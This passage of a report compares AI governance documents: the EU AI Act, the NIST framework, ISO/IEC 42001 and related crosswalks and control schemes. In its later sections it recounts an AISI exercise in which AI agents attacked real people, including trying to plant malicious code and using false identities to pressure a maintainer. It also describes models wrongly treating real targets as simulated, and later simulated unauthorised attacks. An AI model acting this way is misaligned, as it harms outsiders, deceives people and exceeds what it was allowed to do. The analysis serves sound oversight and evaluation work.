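NIST publishes a more detailed table, by Microsoft, for ISO/IEC 42001, but its matches can still be loose. The table matches Govern 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, to ISO guidance on documenting computing, data, tools and people. A company could document all of these for every system it knows about and still miss a chatbot that its marketing department bought.

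Crosswalks also go out of date when the documents they compare change. Microsoft based its crosswalk on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the ISO/IEC 42005 crosswalk that NIST (2025) lists also uses a draft. Every crosswalk based on version 1.0 of the NIST framework will need to be reviewed once NIST finishes version 2.0.

### Data governance in three documents

Dhiman's comparison puts Article 10 of the AI Act, the data controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST's Map and Measure functions in a single row for data governance. The row is accurate, but the individual provisions correspond much less closely than this grouping suggests.

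Two web pages based on Microsoft's table, myctrl.tools' *Data for development and enhancement of AI system* and myctrl.tools' *Acquisition of data*, show the NIST matches for the guidance on two of ISO/IEC 42001's five data controls:

| NIST subcategory | Subject | Matches B.7.2, data for development? | Matches B.7.3, acquisition of data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 2.3 | Sound test design, including the choice of data | Yes | Yes |
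| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience | Yes | No |
| Measure 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | Yes | No |
| Measure 2.10 | Privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Manage 2.2 | Keeping a system useful after release | Yes | No |

One ISO provision matches five NIST subcategories, and the subcategory Map 2.3 matches at least two ISO provisions. The matches are partial. Measure 2.7, for example, covers both the security of a system's data and attacks on the finished system, so good data management satisfies only part of it.

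Neither ISO provision matches Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, so a company that started from these two provisions and followed the table would not reach it. A company that started from the Act would probably find it quickly, because Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their data.

The same data may satisfy two of the documents but not the third, even where their requirements match well. Suppose the mole-software company trains its model on 20,000 photographs, of which 500 show dark skin. That meets the quality rule the company set under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires at least 400. The company can satisfy Map 2.3 by recording how it chose the photographs and that few of them show dark skin. But Article 10 requires the photographs to be sufficiently representative for the software's intended purpose. If 15% of the clinics' patients have dark skin, an authority could reasonably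 object that 2.5% of the photographs is too few.

The opposite can also happen. If the company had required 5,000 such photographs and collected 4,000, its data might still satisfy Article 10, but an ISO auditor could record a nonconformity because the company had missed its own target.

### Three differences that no table removes

Dhiman argues that crosswalks flatten three differences between the documents:

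- **Legal status.** Of the three, only the AI Act is binding.
- **The thing governed.** The Act applies to AI systems and to the companies that make, sell or use them. The NIST framework organises the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system.
- **The idea of risk.** The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because its intended use is on a list. Under the NIST framework an organisation assesses the risk in context, and under ISO/IEC 42001 it judges the risk by its own criteria.

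The difference over risk is the easiest to overlook because all three documents use the same word. An app that identifies edible wild mushrooms is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an organisation using the NIST framework could find a serious danger of poisoning. A well-tested credit-scoring system could be high-risk under the Act even if its remaining risk is modest. Dhiman therefore recommends recording the results under each document separately and never averaging them.

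The difference in legal status is less permanent than the other two, because the Commission can give a standard legal effect by citing it, as it did with EN 18286. Only the Commission can do this, so a consultant's crosswalk table cannot give a standard legal effect. Dhiman makes the same point about harmonised standards. This weakens the claim that the difference can never be bridged, but it strengthens the warning against relying on crosswalks.

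### Attempts at a single set of controls

Dhiman still thinks an organisation can run one set of controls for all three documents. The proposal sorts the controls into eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight. Each control links to the provisions it serves and to the evidence that it works. Dhiman also describes a related scheme for intelligent transport systems, with 12 controls in eight domains.

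The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches ISO/IEC 42001 to a large existing catalogue of controls. It uses a NIST method that classifies each pair of provisions as equal, one containing the other, overlapping or unrelated. This improves on a plain list of matches because a company can see where it has more work to do. Someone still has to judge how far two provisions overlap, and careful people can disagree.

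In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) goes further and proposes a file that software can read and enforce. Each card contains rules that allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person for approval, with references to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. A card for the clinics' letter-writing assistant could require a nurse's approval for any letter that mentions cancer.

Enforcing a rule automatically is much better than leaving it in an unread policy document. But the program that checks a card requires only one reference in each category of framework. It can confirm that a reference exists, but not that the nurse's approval satisfies the cited provision. Mavračić's claim that the cards make compliance "verifiable" is therefore too strong for any requirement that depends on judgement.

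A merged set of controls works well for organizing requirements but is risky for measuring progress, because a manager who sees "data governance: 90% complete" may not notice that the missing 10% is a legal duty.

### Wasted effort or a second look?

The main objection to the overlap is the extra work it creates. Dhiman describes companies where security staff work on ISO/IEC 42001, engineers on the NIST framework and lawyers on the AI Act, each with their own lists of AI systems and risks. A vendor with 12 employees has little time to keep three versions of the same risk list. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 laws, standards and other documents and also found overlapping controls. They add that a single AI decision can break several laws, so penalties can accumulate.

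Nobody seems to have measured the duplicated work well. Dhiman has not tested the merged scheme on real organisations and leaves measuring how much it reduces duplicated controls to future work. Singapore's pilot gives a rough idea of how long testing takes, 50 to 100 hours for many applications, but this does not include the paperwork for other documents.

A simple calculation suggests that merging the shared work would save a modest amount of time. Suppose each of three documents takes a company 300 hours a year, including 120 hours of work common to all three. Doing the common work once saves 240 of the 900 hours. If keeping the merged records up to date takes 60 hours, the net saving is 180 hours, or 20%. A company with more overlap would save more, but the amount of overlap assumed here is a guess until someone measures it.

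Defenders of overlap can reply that separate checks catch different faults. If two assessors each miss one fault in five, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only one fault in 25. This benefit mostly disappears if they rely on the same test report, because an error in the report misleads both. Dhiman's single base of evidence would therefore save money partly by removing the second independent check.

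A sensible compromise is to share the facts and keep some of the judgements separate. The vendor needs only one list of its AI systems and one record of where its data came from. But if its engineers conclude that the hiring tool treats women fairly, its lawyers should examine the selection rates themselves instead of copying that conclusion.

### Many numbers, few limits

The documents overlap most on procedure and least on results. None of them sets a limit that the hiring tool's ratio of 0.70 would automatically break. Nor does any of them set a limit on invented facts, one of the best-known faults of language models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention invented facts, and that the closest control tells organisations to define their own verification measures without prescribing any. Annex B mentions acceptable error rates but gives no figure.

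The many numbers in the documents, such as the EU code's working days for evaluations and ISO/IEC 42006's hours of auditor training, measure how much work people do, so a company can meet all of them with a product that often fails. Kyrychenko and colleagues similarly find that rules on risk assessment describe its structure in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry it out.

The reasons against setting one limit for every use of AI are much weaker for a single narrow use. For software that checks moles, for example, doctors could at least agree on a minimum.

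### Agents that act on their own

AI agents add a further problem, because most of the documents were not written with them in mind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither the AI Act nor the draft standards use "agent" as a legal category. Agents do meet the definition of an AI system, which lawmakers deliberately made technology-neutral. *Mind The Gap* (2026) reports that the NIST framework has no separate definition of agents either.

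The lack of a definition is a minor gap in itself, since a safety rule can apply to an agent without naming it. The bigger gap is in practical guidance. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that the general standards do not explain where in a system to check whether an action needs approval, how to block an unsafe action, or what to record so that someone can reconstruct a disputed action. For example, the clinics' assistant might need approval before cancelling an appointment. If the system checks for this only when the assistant drafts its plan, it could miss a cancellation added later.

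The remaining European standards may help. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on risk management requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account. They also cite The Future Society's prediction that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They themselves conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

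### The July 2026 incident

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows what the documents would have needed to cover. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. This incident is separate from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that the Commission is examining.

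AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so ordinary customers were not using the models in this form. It is fairer to ask whether any of the documents would have required someone to look for such conduct before a model or product reached customers than to blame a product standard for an accident in a government laboratory.

| Document | Nearest provision | Would it have required such a test? |
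|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | No unreasonable safety or security risk | No |
| ALTAI and HUDERIA | Questions about attacks and possible harm | No, though a team could raise the risk itself |
| NIST framework | Human oversight, safety and security | No, because it is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessment and the organisation's own tests | Only if the organisation had identified the risk |
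| AI Act's high-risk rules and EN 18286 | Risk management and robustness | Probably not for a coding agent |
| EU code of practice | Evaluations for loss of control and cyberattacks | Probably, in some form, for a signatory's most advanced models |
| AI Verify | Guidance on testing agents | No; it is voluntary and came out in October |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethical criteria | No |
| AIUC-1 | Outside tests of whether an agent misuses its tools | Possibly, if the supplier wanted the certificate |

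The AI Act's requirements for an agent depend on how it is used. For coding agents, Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties under Article 50 and, in some cases, a separate EU law on product security. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its provider would have to consider more of its possible actions.

The EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes closest to requiring the test. It calls for evaluations of a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities (what it can do). It lists "lawlessness" as a propensity, which includes acting without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of the people affected. It also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

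The developer still designs the test. The code requires a developer to define its risk tiers by capability, but including propensity is optional. A new model that is no more capable than the last one but much more likely to deceive strangers might therefore stay in the same tier.

### What a useful test would look like

AISI's exercise measured capability, and the misconduct was discovered because security staff noticed unusual network traffic. A tester who recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge could have missed it. A test also needs enough runs to catch misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten affected runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other was among 35 that used an OpenAI model. At those rates, a test of ten runs would have about a 90% chance of catching misconduct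 by Mythos 5 at least once, but only about a 25% chance for the OpenAI model. These figures are rough because some agents used material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent.

A model's answers about what it would do are a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

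Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's conduct as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation, though a developer might argue that such a model has done nothing wrong. Their approach is safer because a model that mistakes a real person for a simulated one can do real harm.

### Between the model maker and the product maker

The incident also shows how responsibility can fall between two companies. AISI gives several causes: the agent pursued its goal persistently, some of the tasks contained errors that made an honest solution look impossible, the agent had open internet access, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. The persistence came from the model, and the other causes came from how AISI had set up the exercise.

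A developer could test the same model on solvable tasks without internet access and find no problems. A company building a product could then assume, as AISI had, that the model's training made an explicit ban on deception unnecessary. Both choices would be reasonable, but nobody would have tested the combination.

Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately and gives their makers different duties. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, a signatory to the EU code must give companies that build on its model the information they ask for within 14 days. The letter-writing firm could learn about known weaknesses this way, but it has to do its own testing for faults that appear only when the model has access to the clinics' booking system.

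### People outside the assessment

The software maintainer in the incident was neither a customer of the developer nor a user of the model. Most of the documents would give someone in that position no part in an assessment. HUDERIA comes closest to including them, but its consultation stage is optional. The EU code mentions frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders only as an example of how a developer might monitor a model after release. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for reporting harm, but it is useful only to people who know which company to contact.

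The AI Act gives individuals more rights than the other documents do. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, and those affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer for an explanation. A woman rejected by the hiring tool could use these rights once they apply to the tool. She still could not demand a new test, choose the measure of fairness or appeal against the vendor's conclusion that the gap was acceptable.

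Companies could give affected people a formal role by consulting a panel, or by letting a consumer group or trade union ask for a review of a particular product. Either approach would address companies' practical objection that a language model may affect hundreds of millions of people, who cannot all be consulted.

### Private results and missing proof

Affected people would also need to see the evidence, but most of it is private, including ISO auditors' findings and the results of Singapore's testing programme. Developers that follow the EU code publish summaries of their reports only "as necessary", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed report on how a model attacks computers could help criminals. That reason does not apply to a hiring tool's selection rates, which employers in New York City already have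 to publish.

AISI voluntarily published its account on 4 August, a week after discovering the incident. Even the EU code's reporting deadlines depend mainly on harm that has occurred, so they might not apply to a failed attack. Other testers could still learn from such an attack, and AISI explained its own mistakes in the hope that they would.

Secrecy makes it harder to learn whether any of these documents reduces harm. The better studies of older management standards found some benefits, but there is no comparable evidence for AI standards. Dhiman's plan for testing the merged controls would count duplicated controls and detected gaps. Those counts would show whether the scheme saves work and finds omissions, but not whether it reduces harm.

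A more direct method would be to repeat the same test on successive models and see whether their conduct improves after a company adopts a document. AISI has begun to produce results that could be used this way. According to its list of posts, it announced in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had signed the EU code by then. One comparison cannot show that the code failed, because the model might have behaved even worse without it. To judge the code's effect, researchers would need results for many models, from companies that signed and companies that did not.
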